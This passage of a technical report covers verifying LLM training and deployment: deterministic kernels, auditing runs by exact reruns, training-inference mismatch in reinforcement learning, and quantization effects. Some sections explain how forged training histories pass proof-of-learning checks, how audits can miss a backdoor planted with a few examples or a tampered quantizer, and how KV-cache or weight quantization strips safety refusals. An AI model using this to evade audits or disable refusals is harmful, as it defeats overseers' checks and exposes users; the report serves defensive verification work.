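| Atomic additions | Threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish | Use a kernel with a fixed order |
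| Kernel selection | A library times several kernels and picks the fastest, which can vary | Turn off the timing |
| Network changes | After a network card fails, GPUs may combine their gradients in a different order | Fix the method and the number of channels |
| Cluster size | A different number of GPUs splits the sums, and often the data, differently | Define both orders without reference to the cluster |

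Batch-invariant kernels, which the next section covers, remove a further cause, the number of requests that a GPU processes together.

Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job on 64 and on 128 healthy GPUs and found a larger difference in loss than a defective GPU caused. An engineer who tries to reproduce a problem on a smaller cluster therefore can't tell from the loss whether the hardware is at fault.

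PyTorch has settings to address nondeterminism from atomic additions and kernel selection. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the command `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` selects deterministic versions of operations where they exist and stops with an error for operations known to have none. With the option `warn_only=True`, the fast attention kernels print a warning but still run nondeterministically, so a checker should confirm that this option is off. The user must also fix the random seeds in every library used. Even then, PyTorch doesn't guarantee the same results on another release or platform, or between a CPU and a GPU.

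According to PyTorch, deterministic operations are often slower. At ByteDance, however, Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01% in the time per step after engineers had rewritten some kernels. Debugging also took 70% less time. The step-time figure applies to repeating a run with the same software on the same kind of GPU.

Getting the same bits from different kinds of chip is much harder. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random number generators also differ, so the same seed gives different numbers. Microsoft's *RepDL* library guarantees bitwise identical training and inference across hardware by fixing the order of every sum and rounding mathematical functions correctly. Without it, even dividing by 10 in PyTorch's deterministic mode can give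 different results on two devices. RepDL covers only some of PyTorch's functions, and Microsoft describes it as a research project that isn't for production. Its training example is a small classifier of handwritten digits.

Microsoft's page for RepDL doesn't state how much the library slows computation, but figures exist for RepOps, a similar library from the company Gensyn. *Verde* (2025) reports an overhead of 300% in some setups when training DistilBERT, a small language model, on one GPU. Gensyn found a higher overhead when it trained a larger model on many GPUs.

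### Rerunning segments

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-parameter language model whose training anyone can check step by step. Gensyn trained it on 48 GPUs for about 28 days and published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The order of the data depends only on the training seed and the list of files, not on the number of GPUs. An auditor can therefore use one device to do each GPU's share of a step in turn, add the gradients in the order the cluster used, and compare the hash of the result with the published one. The device can be an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

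Donaghy and colleagues report that reproducible training takes about five times as long as ordinary PyTorch. That comparison favours the reproducible run, which used 8-bit arithmetic while PyTorch used 16-bit, and which wasn't computing hashes. With a hash at every step, as in the actual training, it was 6.7 times slower. Partly because of this slowdown, the model trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and scores lower on benchmarks. *CertiSum* (2026) also aims for bitwise identical training across platforms and cluster layouts, using 4-bit numbers.

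Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each check a few steps, so that nobody has to rerun everything. The run had about 85,000 steps, which the checkpoints divide into about 850 segments. At the speed the researchers measured on an eight-GPU machine, one of those GPUs would need about 15 minutes per step, 25 hours per segment and more than two years for the whole run.

How many segments are enough depends on how much an attacker altered. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, 10 of them altered, and an auditor reruns n different ones at random. The chance that all n are clean is

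(990/1000) × (989/999) × … × ((991 − n)/(1001 − n))

If an attacker altered 10 of a run's 1,000 training segments, an auditor would need to rerun 258 segments, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered segment. At 25 hours each, those reruns would take one GPU about nine months. The auditor would need only 29 reruns if 100 segments were altered, but 950 if only one was. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch a trainer who skipped much of the work, but it could easily miss one who slipped a few poisoned examples into a single segment.

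The calculation also assumes that the trainer can't adapt to the auditor's choice, so the trainer has to publish hashes of all the checkpoints before the auditor picks any. Each segment must start from exactly the file that ended the previous one, or an attacker could swap the weights in between. The first file must match the declared starting weights, and the last must be the released model.

A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because a defective chip would also cause one. At ByteDance's rate of detected incidents, a run the size of Open-1B has less than a 2% chance of having an incident, so an unexplained mismatch there would be strong evidence of another cause. At that rate, the Llama 3 run, with 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, would have about 11 incidents, so auditors of a run that large would need a rule for honest errors. Rerunning the segment on a third machine can show whose result was wrong,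 but not why.

### Audits that don't need identical bits

Most developers won't accept a fivefold slowdown, so researchers have looked for ways to audit ordinary training. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints and records which data each step used. The verifier reruns selected steps, usually those that changed the weights most, and accepts the record if the recomputed weights are close enough to the saved ones.

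The method's weakness is that it accepts a rerun that is only "close enough". In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who has only the finished model can construct a false training history that passes, using less compute than real training. In 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues, who included some of the method's inventors, produced forgeries that took even less compute and worked under a range of verification settings. They concluded that setting a secure tolerance would require solving open problems in learning theory. Requiring reruns to match exactly removes the tolerance that these forgeries exploit.

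Proof-of-training-data, which Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced in 2023, tests checkpoints for traces of the training data. A model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on. If the trainer claims that a segment of training used certain documents, the next checkpoint should show this effect on them. Running the model on the documents takes much less compute than repeating the training. But Donaghy and colleagues object that both this method and proof-of-learning could miss a backdoor, because a few examples are enough to plant one. The objection is serious because a handful of extra documents hardly affects the average that the test measures.

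Another approach is to record the rounding. Megha Srivastava and colleagues (2024) have the trainer compute in higher precision than the model needs and then round. When a value is so close to the boundary between two numbers that another GPU might round it the other way, the trainer records the direction and the auditor rounds the same way. The results matched exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The scheme is called optimistic because everyone accepts the result unless an auditor disputes it. *Verde* adds a referee to settle disputes by finding the first operation on which two parties disagree and recomputing only that one.

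If the customer-service company pays a provider to fine-tune its model, the company may lack the hardware even for a partial rerun. A zero-knowledge proof would suit it better. The provider produces a short mathematical proof that the declared computation on the committed data gives these weights, and the company can check it in a fraction of a second without seeing the data. But producing the proof is very slow. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

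*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so a thousand steps would take five to nine hours. The method replaces floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones and approximates some functions, so the provider has to train with that arithmetic and can't prove an ordinary run afterwards. The proof also doesn't cover how the original weights were produced.

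*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different situation, in which strangers pool their computers to train one model and each holds a few layers. It places trusted machines between the layers to compare each message with a running average of earlier ones and exclude participants whose messages deviate too far or too often. The method doesn't require repeating any calculations, and it was tested on models of up to 4 billion parameters and with up to 176 participants. It caught strong attacks more reliably than weak ones. That is adequate for preventing sabotage, the aim of the attacks tested, but the tests give little evidence about whether the method would catch an attacker who wants a backdoor and keeps the messages looking normal.

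| Method | Largest model reported | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun, Open-1B | 1.61 billion parameters | Training is five or more times slower |
| Proof-of-learning | About 24 million, an image classifier | Forgeries pass within the tolerance |
| Proof-of-training-data | 124 million in the main tests | Can miss a few added examples |
| Recorded rounding | 117 million | Extra precision and storage |
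| Zero-knowledge proof, Kaizen | 10 million | About 15 minutes per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof, LoRA only | Added matrices of rank 16 | Requires approximate arithmetic |
| SENTINEL | 4 billion | Statistical check, needs trusted machines |

These models are all much smaller than the leading ones, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. To check a leading model, an outsider currently has to rely on the developer's records and any reruns the developer permits.

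### Honest reruns with compromised tools

An exact rerun shows that the declared code, data and tools produce the published weights, but it doesn't show that the tools are free of errors. If the trainer and the auditor both use a framework that wrongly multiplies one gradient by eight, they will get the same wrong weights and the audit will pass. Donaghy and colleagues correctly write that their audit guarantees the model "was trained exactly as declared". They also claim that it can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data, but it can do so only if auditors rerun the affected step, and it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the disclosed data.

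Rerunning training on different hardware helps detect a tampered compiler or library. If an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU and a CPU all produce the same bits, a backdoor in NVIDIA's closed compiler could have altered the weights only if the other two toolchains had backdoors with exactly the same effect. Fixing the order of every operation makes this comparison possible, which gives training some of the protection that diverse double-compiling gives compilers.

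The protection is incomplete for Open-1B because every replay depends on RepOps, a proprietary library. A fault or backdoor in the code that all its versions share would appear in every replay. To rule that out, someone outside Gensyn would have to write a second library that follows the same arithmetic rules and get the same hashes with it.

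## Matching the training engine and the inference engine in reinforcement learning

Auditors who rerun a training segment use the same program as the original run. A reinforcement learning job, however, runs the same model in two programs, a training engine and an inference engine, and training can collapse if their results diverge.

The customer-service company might use reinforcement learning to reward its model for solving customers' problems. The model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens of better answers more likely and those of worse answers less likely. The cycle then repeats with the new weights. Writing the answers takes most of the time; *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of about 80%.

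An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates text quickly because it keeps a KV cache and batches many requests, but it doesn't compute gradients. A training engine such as Megatron-LM or PyTorch's FSDP computes gradients but would generate text slowly. Most systems therefore use both. They copy the weights into the inference engine, generate answers there, and pass the answers to the training engine, which recalculates each token's probability and computes the gradients.

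### Two probabilities for one token

The training and inference engines should give every token the same probability when their weights are identical. In practice, the probabilities can differ because the engines use different kernels, split the model differently among GPUs and round at different points. The inference engine also processes an answer one token at a time, while the training engine processes the whole answer at once. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics problem. After "The problem states", the inference engine chose "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

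For one token, the mismatch ratio is

k = p_train / p_infer

where p_train and p_infer are the probabilities from the training and inference engines. The logarithm of k is the log-probability gap. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratios multiply and the gaps add up. A steady gap of 0.001 over 5,000 tokens adds up to 5, which gives a ratio of e⁵, or about 148, for the whole answer. For a 200-token reply to a customer, the same gap gives a ratio of only 1.22.

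The inference engine picks the tokens, so it tends to pick ones it gives a higher probability than the training engine does, and the gaps add up. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.07 over 5,000 tokens. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, studied a small reasoning model whose answers averaged about 5,600 tokens. They measured an average log-probability gap of 0.00065 per token, with the inference engine's value higher. The total is about 3.7, so a typical answer was roughly 39 times as likely under the inference engine as under the training engine.

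### How training becomes off-policy

The gradient formula assumes that the answers come from the policy, meaning the probabilities that training is adjusting. Training is on-policy when this holds and off-policy otherwise. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the training engine gives it 0.1. The token appears in the answers twice as often as the formula assumes, so it counts twice as much as it should in the update. The mismatch makes training off-policy even before any model weights change.

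Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. When the lab did not correct for the mismatch between the training and inference engines, the loss spiked around step 318 and the reward collapsed. Training went smoothly when the lab corrected for the mismatch, and also when it made the two engines match bit for bit.

Zhong and colleagues isolated the cause by building VeXact, an inference engine that uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine, so the two engines' log-probabilities match exactly. They ran the same training with VeXact and with vLLM. The first test used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update from each batch of answers. With vLLM, the reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With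 VeXact, the model reached a reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534.

GRPO, a more common algorithm, compares several answers to the same question and often makes several updates from one batch. To limit these updates, it clips the ratio of each token's current probability to its old one. Developers can recompute the old probability in the training engine or use the value the inference engine recorded. Zhong and colleagues found that training Qwen3-1.7B failed with both methods. With recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With recorded values, the reward dropped to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93.

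The usual monitor did not detect the start of the first failure. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With recomputation, it compares the training engine's new probabilities with that engine's old ones, so it can't show a gap between the training and inference engines. The estimate stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was falling.

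Using the recorded values fixes that comparison, but the optimizer still improves the model as the training engine computes it, and the improvement may not carry over to the inference engine. When Zhong and colleagues checked tokens from the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities had moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when using VeXact. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, point out that the mismatch between the engines also matters after training, because users get their answers from an inference engine.

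### Correcting the gradient

Importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by k, the training engine's probability for the token divided by the inference engine's. In the example above, k is 0.1/0.2, which cancels the doubled weight. If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.1, k is 100, and that token can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling prevents such large ratios by capping k, often at 2. This introduces some bias but makes the updates less erratic.

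Truncation is enough for some runs but not others. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it already solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts, so a working algorithm should approach 100%. Uncorrected GRPO in bf16 peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another before it collapsed. Truncation raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but didn't prevent collapse. Weighting or discarding whole answers by their total ratio kept training stable, but it was slow and peaked at 95%.

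Qiu and colleagues generated answers in FP8, an eight-bit format, and had better results than Qi and colleagues. With the correction capped at 2, an 8-billion-parameter model learned about as well as it did in bf16, but it lost accuracy without the correction. One possible reason for the difference between the two groups' results is that Qiu and colleagues made one update from each batch, while Qi and colleagues made four.

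### Reducing the mismatch itself

Switching both engines from bf16 to fp16 adds three fraction bits, making rounding steps eight times finer. Qi and colleagues found that this made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. On their 1,460 problems, the best fp16 run reached 99%, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered any more. Keeping training in bf16 and running only the inference engine in fp32 also prevented collapse, but generation took almost three times as long.

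The drawback of fp16 is its narrow range. Values above 65,504 overflow, and small gradients round to zero unless the framework multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterwards. Mainstream frameworks do this automatically, but Qi and colleagues warn that values may still overflow in very large models.

Mixture-of-experts models have another source of mismatch, the router in each layer that picks the few experts to process each token. A tiny difference in the router's scores can send the token to a different expert, which can change the result far more than rounding would. Wenhan Ma and colleagues proposed recording the inference engine's routing choices and replaying them in the training engine. This removes routing differences but not the other numerical ones.

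Ke and colleagues (October 2026) tried to find the smallest change that would stabilize training. A compiled program can merge two operations and keep the intermediate value in fp32, while an uncompiled one rounds it to bf16. By default, vLLM compiles the model and the Hugging Face training code doesn't. Training was stable when both engines were compiled or neither was, and collapsed when only one was. The researchers then changed the uncompiled training code to round where vLLM rounds. Doing this only for RoPE, the calculation that encodes token positions, prevented collapse in all four models. They tested only Qwen models on mathematics, and other architectures may need changes elsewhere.

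### Batch-invariant kernels and bitwise agreement

The strictest remedy is to make both engines produce the same bits. This is impossible while the inference engine's result for a request depends on how many other requests the server is handling, though not on their text. Thinking Machines Lab traced this effect to batch size (see the first section). For example, if a request has 1,000 earlier tokens in the KV cache, the attention kernel may split them evenly among four cores on a quiet server but leave them all to one core on a busy server.

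Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size. For attention, the lab split the tokens into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. For matrix multiplication, it used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.

Both major open inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this. In the table, SGLang's slowdown and version number are from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The rest is from the current documentation pages, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*.

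| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| How to turn it on | `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` | `--enable-deterministic-inference` |
| Chips | Recent NVIDIA GPUs, AMD Instinct, Intel | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Ascend |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Tested on several, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b | Example given for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Status | Beta | Available since version 0.5.3 |
| Slowdown | No current figure | 34% on average in September 2025 |

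Thinking Machines Lab's own version, built on vLLM, was 62% slower than ordinary vLLM, but on a different workload. In 50 trials, LMSYS got up to 18 different outputs from SGLang in normal mode and always the same output in deterministic mode. SGLang also accepts a random seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable at temperatures above 0. Reinforcement learning needs such temperatures to produce varied answers.

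Even a repeatable inference engine won't match a training engine that uses different kernels. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers checked every kernel that computes the model's outputs and used vLLM's versions in TorchTitan, a training framework. Qwen3-1.7B then earned a higher reward over 100 steps than with mismatched kernels, but training was 2.4 times slower. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that by May 2026, capturing the whole model as a graph of GPU operations, which avoids Python's overhead, had cut generation time in this setup from 262 seconds to 5.4. The comparison is with an earlier version of the same setup, so it doesn't show how much slower the setup is than ordinary training.

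A more useful figure for vLLM and Megatron comes from *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026), which made a training step for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B take 25% longer (1,534 seconds instead of 1,225). IsoExec lists every choice that can affect rounding, such as the kernel, the number format and the order of additions, and compares a hash of each engine's list. It also adds numbers in a fixed tree order that doesn't depend on how many GPUs share a layer, an idea from *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

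Jiang found no meaningful gain in reward from bitwise agreement over 50 steps. This is weak evidence against its usefulness, because the mixture-of-experts run that Zhong and colleagues studied with vLLM was still improving at step 50 and began to fail only after step 280.

The cheaper remedies leave some mismatch:

| Remedy | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | An extra forward pass, about a quarter of the training computation (Qi and colleagues) |
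| fp16 in both engines | No loss of speed in tests (Qi and colleagues) |
| Replaying expert choices | Recording the experts chosen for every token |
| Aligned rounding, RoPE only | 0.9–2.0% more training computation (Ke and colleagues) |
| Aligned rounding, three regions | 5.3–10.9% more training computation (Ke and colleagues) |
| Bitwise agreement | 25% longer steps (Jiang) |

A team training a dense model (one without experts) can reasonably start with fp16 or aligned rounding. Bitwise agreement is worth its drawbacks when the team is debugging a new algorithm, because it rules out a mismatch between the training and inference engines as a cause of failure.

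### Where the mismatch arises

Qi and colleagues call bf16's low precision the root cause of the mismatch. Yu, Zhao and colleagues re-examined this claim in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They ran two models in bf16 on vLLM and on Hugging Face's training code, and compared the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at 6,000 positions.

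| Model and position | Standard deviation of the gap | Gaps larger than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.079 | 0.003% |
| Mixture of experts, same experts in every layer | 0.240 | 4.51% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in at least one layer | 0.343 | 10.35% |

Rounding can explain the small gaps in the dense model, but not the large ones in the mixture-of-experts model. The engines chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of that model's 24 layers. Even where they agreed in every layer, the gaps were three times as large as in the dense model. Earlier disagreements may have affected later tokens, but Yu and colleagues couldn't test this because the engines had agreed throughout the preceding text for only 0.25% of tokens. They conclude that routing disagreement amplifies the mismatch but isn't its only source. Confirming how much it contributes would require replaying the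 same routes in both engines.

They also found a flaw in fixed caps. The ratio depends on both the engines' disagreement and the token's probability p in the training engine:

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token, where the odds are p/(1 − p). The spread of ε hardly depends on p. If ε is 1, a token with p = 0.1 has a ratio of 2.55, while one with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 1.02. A cap of 2 therefore reduces the first ratio but not the second, even though ε is the same for both tokens. The researchers' alternative, calibrated importance sampling, limits e^ε to the same value (3.3 by default) for every token with p up to 0.995, and applies a looser limit to tokens with higher p.

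Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over three runs per method, was as follows:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99% | 35.83% | 68.26% |
| fp16 | 31.02% | 36.07% | 68.53% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 31.40% | 36.02% | 69.14% |
| IcePop, which ignores tokens with extreme ratios | 34.18% | 36.73% | 68.99% |
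| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.78% | 37.16% | 69.88% |

The new method leads IcePop by less than one point on each model, which is weak evidence from three runs that it is better. More strikingly, fp16 barely helped, whereas Qi and colleagues found that it improved a mixture-of-experts model too. Short answers may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues trained on school-level problems, and a sample of answers from their smallest model averaged about 128 tokens, so small gaps between the engines had little chance to add up. Their results are therefore a poor guide to training on long chains of reasoning.

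The experiments by Ke and colleagues are also evidence that low precision isn't the root cause. Their bf16 runs were stable when both engines rounded in the same places. In two of three models, raising the precision of one operation in the training engine widened the gap. Stability depends on whether the engines' results match. Higher precision usually helps because it shrinks the differences, but it can't guarantee that both engines select the same experts.

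### What to log and when to stop

A team should store the raw log-probability that the inference engine recorded for each token and, before the first update, compare it with the value the training engine computes using the same weights. The most useful summary is the average gap per token, log p_infer − log p_train, which estimates the KL divergence between the engines. The team should also log the total gap per answer, the share of tokens whose probability ratio falls outside the algorithm's clipping range, the reward, and accuracy on separate validation problems. For a mixture-of-experts model, it should also log how often the engines choose different experts.

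These limits are reasonable starting points, though none of the experiments above tested them:

| Measure | Pause and investigate | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap, if the engines should match bit for bit | | Any value other than 0 |
| KL per token, averaged over 20 steps | Twice its average in the first 50 steps | 0.01 |
| Tokens outside the clipping range before the first update | 5% | 10% |
| Validation accuracy | One unusually large drop | Two drops in a row while the KL rises |

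The limit of 0.01 is based on a run Jiang describes, in which the company Fireworks trained the model GLM-5.2. The KL was about 0.013, clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20.

A run can still collapse when its KL is far below 0.01. Before training, Ke and colleagues measured 0.00038 for an 8-billion-parameter model that later collapsed, and 0.00072 for a smaller model with aligned RoPE rounding that stayed stable. The KL's trend is more informative, because Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before every collapse. But Qiu and colleagues found that in mixture-of-experts models the KL also rises in runs that keep learning, so a doubling in those models is a reason to check validation accuracy rather than to stop the run.

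The largest single-token gap in a batch is a poor reason to stop, because Zhong and colleagues saw gaps near 1.0 in batches whose average gap was small. The tokens with the largest gaps can still help engineers find the operation at fault.

After stopping a run, the team should fix the mismatch and resume from a checkpoint saved before the KL began to rise. They should do this even if the reward is recovering, because the reward in the Qwen3-1.7B run with recomputed probabilities also recovered for hundreds of steps before the run collapsed.

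## Checking a quantized model

The remedies in the previous section make two programs compute the same results from the same weights. Quantization changes the weights on purpose, so a checker can't require a quantized model to give the same answers as the original. The checker has to decide which differences are acceptable.

Developers quantize mainly to save memory. The customer-service company's 140 GB model uses 16 bits per weight. With four bits per weight and a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, it takes about 37 GB and fits on one data-centre GPU.

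### Rounding to four bits

Four bits can represent 16 values. The simplest method divides a block of weights by a scale that maps the largest weight to the largest available integer, then rounds the results. Suppose a block holds the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, and the integers run from −7 to 7. The scale is 0.70/7 = 0.1. Dividing by it gives 7, −3.1, 1.2 and 0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. The file stores these integers and the scale, and the inference engine multiplies each integer by the scale to get 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.

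Rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale, here 0.05. But a single outlier can increase the rounding error for a whole block. If a fifth weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1, and the other four weights would become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Quantizers therefore use small blocks, often of 16 to 128 weights.

Popular methods improve on plain rounding. GPTQ and AWQ run sample texts through the model and choose the values that change its calculations least. GGUF files, which the programs llama.cpp and Ollama run, mostly use "k-quants", which search for the scales that minimize each block's rounding error. A name such as Q4_K_M means about four bits per weight, with some layers at higher precision. NVFP4 is a floating-point format like FP8, but with four bits.

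A checker who has the original checkpoint can rerun the same quantizer with the same settings and compare hashes. If the quantizer is deterministic, a mismatch exposes a swapped file or a tampered tool. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) lists earlier research on the second threat, in which a compromised quantization tool changed the direction of rounding. A match doesn't show how the rounding affected the model's answers.

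### Weights, activations and the KV cache

Weight quantization happens once, before deployment, and its result is stored in the weight file. Activation quantization rounds the intermediate values the model computes for each request. Those values depend on the user's text, so nobody can inspect them in advance. KV-cache quantization rounds the cached attention keys and values, which take up a growing share of memory as conversations get longer.

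The cache format is usually a server setting, so hashing the model file won't detect a change to it. Two servers can load the same signed file and give different answers because one of them compresses its cache.

Evidence about one kind of quantization doesn't carry over to the others. *QUADS* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with an inference engine that used NVFP4 for both weights and activations, and traced most of the instability to the activations. Likewise, a test of a model with 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache doesn't cover the same model with an 8-bit cache.

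### Why average scores mislead

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantization, it gets 50 of those 800 wrong and 50 of the other 200 right. The score is still 80%, although a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these changes "flips". They tested six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

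Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer, because small disturbances change wrong answers more often than right ones. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. On a multiple-choice exam, the chat version of Llama 2 70B put an average of 0.76 more probability on its first choice than on its second when it was right, and 0.43 more when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

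Perplexity, the usual measure of quality for quantized models, has the same weakness. It is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so for a given text it depends only on the product of the probabilities the model gives the tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 before quantization and 0.4 and 0.25 after, the product is 0.1 both times and the perplexity doesn't change.

### Measuring how much changed

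Counting flips requires questions with known answers. A checker can instead give both models any text, including the company's own conversations, and compare their probabilities for each next token. One measure of the difference is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the original model gives "refund" 0.50, "credit" 0.40 and "voucher" 0.10, and the quantized model gives them 0.44, 0.47 and 0.09, the total variation is (0.06 + 0.07 + 0.01)/2 = 0.07. The most likely token has also changed from "refund" to "credit".

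Reports more often give the KL divergence, but total variation is easier to interpret. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured both for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of tokens for which the model's first choice changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, so a total variation of 0.03 means about 3% of first choices changed. The same KL divergence could mean four times as many changed choices for one model and text as for another. The rule for total variation was less accurate on code, where fewer first choices changed in two newer models than it predicted.

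Neither measure shows whether the changes are for better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, higher KL divergence was associated with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. Among these, divergence still correlated with how many answers changed, but not with how many of the changes were improvements. A large divergence is therefore a good reason to reject a file, but small divergences can't show which of two good files is better.

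Some flips come from sampling rather than quantization. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a 1-bit model and its full-precision original differed on 22.2% of prompts in whether any of their sampled answers endorsed a stereotype. Sampling alone would have produced a difference on 16.6%, so reporting only the 22.2% would greatly exaggerate the effect of quantization. Running both models at temperature 0 with batch-invariant kernels eliminates this noise.

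### Refusals lost in the KV cache

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but standard quality tests contain few such requests, so a model can lose this behaviour without a noticeable change in its scores. *KVQuant* (2024) introduced a way to compress the KV cache to four bits and reported that perplexity rose by less than 0.02, but perplexity on ordinary text doesn't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

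*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested refusals directly, using 1,894 prompts and eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It quantized only the cache and left the weights at 16 bits. Its main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the prompts it had originally refused, although its perplexity rose only 3%.

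Other models behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at four bits, but its perplexity had already risen sharply at six bits, so an operator would have noticed. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.8% at four bits. Gemma 2 9B was safe at three bits but lost 91.8% at two. Perplexity also gave false alarms. At three bits, Llama's perplexity rose a lot, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

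The effect also occurs with less extreme compression. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM with an 8-bit floating-point cache, the model lost 30.3% of its refusals in the e5m2 format, which has two fraction bits, and 7.1% in e4m3, which has three. It lost 0.2% in a simulation with 8-bit integers. Describing a cache only as "8-bit" is therefore too vague for a safety test.

According to the researchers, refusal depends on a small part of each key and value vector. Suppose one channel (one position in the vector) has values that span 30 units, and all channels share a 4-bit scale. The scale has 15 steps of 2 units each, so a channel that spans only 1 unit is rounded to one or two values. If the model uses that channel to recognize harmful requests, it can no longer tell them from harmless ones, although most of the vector is nearly intact.

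This suggests giving small groups of channels their own scales. Doing so cut Gemma's loss at two bits from about 92% to 2.7%, but barely helped Qwen at four bits. For Qwen, keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. No single repair suited every model, so a team has to test the repaired version too.

### Refusals and bias after weight quantization

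Weight quantization can have the same effect. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about seven billion parameters. In nine combinations, the quality score fell by less than 2 points or rose, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points.

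Seven of those nine cases were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files. GGUF files of about five bits or more stayed within 3 percentage points of the original model's refusal rate. A language model judged the answers and may have made errors, but all nine cases remained after a stronger model relabelled 11,470 of the answers.

Quantization can also change a model's bias without a clear sign in its perplexity. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three models at five precision levels (16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits) on 12,148 questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people of different ages did something. The correct response is always that the answer is unknown. Each model answered every question five times at each precision level, which produced 911,100 records.

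For each model, the paper selected the questions on which the 16-bit version never gave the stereotypical answer in five runs, then counted those on which the model gave it at least once after quantization.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
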